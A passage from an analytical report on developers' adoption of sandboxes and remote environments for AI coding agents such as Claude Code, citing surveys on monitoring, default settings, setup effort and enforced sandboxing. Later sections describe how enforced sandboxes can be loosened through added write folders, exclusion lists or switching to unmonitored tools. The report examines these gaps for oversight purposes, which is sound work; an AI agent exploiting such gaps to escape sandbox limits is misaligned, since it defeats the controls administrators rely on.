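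The true share of cloud work is higher than the index shows, because Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can also run in the cloud and the index doesn't record where they ran. It also excludes private repositories, where company agent fleets such as Stripe's do most of their work. Developers may also choose Claude Code or Codex for model quality or price, regardless of where it runs.

Accounts from three companies are more encouraging about remote environments. Stripe's engineers already used devboxes before Minions arrived, so adopting the agents didn't mean giving up a familiar way of working. Ramp's staff took up Inspect voluntarily. 12 Grams of Carbon reports that its company's remote agents produce more than 30% of pull requests entirely through Slack. At each company, a team built and maintained the environment for everyone else. This suggests that developers will hand tasks to a remote agent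 once the environment is set up. It doesn't show that they would happily move their own editor and tools to a remote machine, and none of the accounts describes the people who refused.

A developer who says that they dislike remote environments may be objecting to any of several things, which need different solutions.

Delay is the easiest complaint to fix. Developers can keep the editor on their laptops, and the company can start sessions from snapshots. If the complaints stop after these changes, delay was the cause.

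Losing a personal set-up is harder to solve. Developers spend years adjusting their shell, shortcuts and editor, and a standard machine image contains none of this. The eight people in the SideKernel survey who complained about setting everything up again had mostly used local sandboxes, so developers can lose a familiar environment without moving to a data centre. Denicola chooses to work remotely, on a virtual machine at home that he configured himself, which suggests that developers don't always object to distance.

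Attachment to a personal set-up can also be a reason to want isolation. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they didn't want Claude to update anything on their machine or in their local environment. A remote agent can't disturb the developer's set-up, so developers have more reason to object when they have to work in the remote environment themselves than when only the agent does.

Distrust of monitoring is the hardest reason to measure, partly because developers want some kinds of monitoring. In the same survey, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed. But such a record can also include the developer's prompts. Claude Code's cloud sessions link commits to the transcript by default, so a colleague who reviews the code may also be able to read the developer's unclear early prompts. None of these surveys included a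 question about whether developers mind this.

The interviews contain more evidence of distrust towards AI companies. One person thought about where their code went and whether a company might train a model on it, and another was more comfortable with models hosted inside their own company. Self-hosting would reassure both, but it could further worry someone who distrusts their employer, because the employer would run the machine and could keep the logs. A company that hears privacy complaints would need to ask whom its developers distrust before it pays for self-hosting.

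### A sandbox that is already on

Turning the sandbox on by default requires no decision from developers, so it should mainly help those who have never considered using one. The SideKernel survey included 21 such developers. If all 21 had kept a default sandbox, the share of agent users with one would have risen from 38% to 69%. The 69% is an upper limit, since some would have turned the sandbox off at the first problem.

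None of the surveys compares sandbox use before and after a change of default, so there is no direct evidence for the size of the effect. UpGuard's data offer an indirect hint. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding the agent from doing something, whereas 22.2% allowed it to delete files without asking. Claude Code suggests the permissive rules when the developer wants to get on with the work, but to forbid something, the developer generally has to think of the danger and edit the settings. The gap is large, although some developers may keep their prohibitions in another settings file that UpGuard didn't collect.

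Developers will leave a default sandbox on only if it works with their ordinary projects. Docker and Watchman don't run in Claude Code's sandbox, so if Anthropic turned it on for everyone, many developers would run into a failure on the first day and learn how to switch it off. The sandbox also didn't run directly on Windows as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation. Windows users needed WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, and those with the older WSL1 had to upgrade or work without the sandbox.

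People may also rely on the sandbox too much. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three of the 18 interviewees said they paid less attention there. This is sensible only if the sandbox hides everything valuable from the agent, which Claude Code's sandbox doesn't do by default.

### Less work to set up

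In written answers to the SideKernel survey, people who had used a sandbox asked for sandboxes that were "nearly invisible" and needed little management. They also wanted to save a working set-up as a template and reuse it. One person suggested an image with all the tools already installed, which gave Prasakis the idea for SideKernel's `save` command.

Prasakis designed SideKernel around the three most common complaints, but he hasn't tested whether it gets more people to use a sandbox. He reports only that he uses it every day. Ramp's experience is better evidence that less set-up leads to more use, although easy set-up wasn't the only reason people used Inspect.

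Better sandbox software can solve only part of the problem, because much of the set-up depends on the project. SideKernel can forward a port automatically, but it can't determine which database the login test uses or where the password is stored. Someone who knows the project has to supply those details, and a company can have one person do it for everybody. If 200 developers each spend half an hour connecting the same database, the work takes 100 hours and costs $10,000 at $100 an hour. A shared template that takes one engineer four hours to write would cost $400.

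Easier setup also makes a sandbox more attractive to people who have already decided against one. Six of the seven former users said the benefit hadn't been worth the effort. A company can't easily change how likely an accident is, but it can reduce the effort. People who have never considered a sandbox won't look for an easier one, though, so the company may need to provide a setup template and also turn the sandbox on by default.

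### Making it compulsory

A company can also make this decision for its developers. In Claude Code, administrators can require the sandbox, stop the agent from running commands if the sandbox can't start, and prevent it from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. A separate managed setting blocks bypass mode. GitHub made Copilot's built-in local sandboxing generally available in October 2026.

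Companies can require Claude Code's sandbox, but developers can still loosen it. According to the documentation, the list of folders a sandbox may write to combines the company's entries with the developer's, so a developer can add folders the company left out. For exceptions that allow reading inside blocked folders, administrators can choose to apply only the company's entries. Commands on an exclusion list run outside the sandbox even when retries outside it are turned off. Some of this freedom is necessary, because tools that manage servers often need to write outside the project. As a result, a company that requires sandboxing may not know how much each sandbox protects.

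Docker argues that bypass mode is a personal choice for one developer but a policy matter when a hundred developers each decide for themselves. Docker sells software for central control, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives its argument some support. The researchers asked developers how much freedom they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. An agent's freedom seems to depend much more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities for 2.1%, with most of the rest unexplained.

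Developers also don't seem to become more careful when the stakes are higher. In the same survey, 65 people worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had better safeguards elsewhere, such as test systems that can't affect patients or machines. Still, a company that lets individual developers choose their own safeguards can't assume its riskiest projects will have the most protection.

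Enforcing the sandbox may push developers towards tools that nobody monitors. If the sandbox keeps the approved agent from reaching the database and a fix is due today, a developer might paste the code into a chatbot or use another agent through a personal account. The company then loses both the sandbox and its logs. It would have been safer to let the developer turn off the sandbox in the approved tool, where an administrator could at least have seen that it was off.

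Most developers could easily switch to another agent. Of those Wu and colleagues surveyed, 91.1% used at least two agents and 73.8% used at least three. More than half used a general chatbot for coding. The 39% who often reached a usage limit before finishing a task already had a reason to move between tools. Deadlines also encourage shortcuts. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they gave up reading the code when they had three hours to deliver it.

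This shows that developers have the means and a motive to leave an enforced sandbox, but not how many do. The compliance budget predicts that more developers will leave if the sandbox causes more trouble. The same rule may go almost unnoticed in a project it fits, but could use up a developer's patience in a morning in a project with six internal services. A company can test this by enforcing the sandbox in a few teams first. If those teams use the approved agent less but produce as much code as before, that would suggest the work has moved elsewhere.

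Companies can also use controls that don't depend on which tool a developer uses. The limited accounts Fisher recommends would restrict an unapproved agent too, but they wouldn't stop someone from pasting private code into a chatbot.

How quickly developers can get an exception also matters. For the developer with the login test, waiting an hour for a route to the database is probably less trouble than setting up another tool, but if approval takes two weeks, the developer will have found another way long before then.
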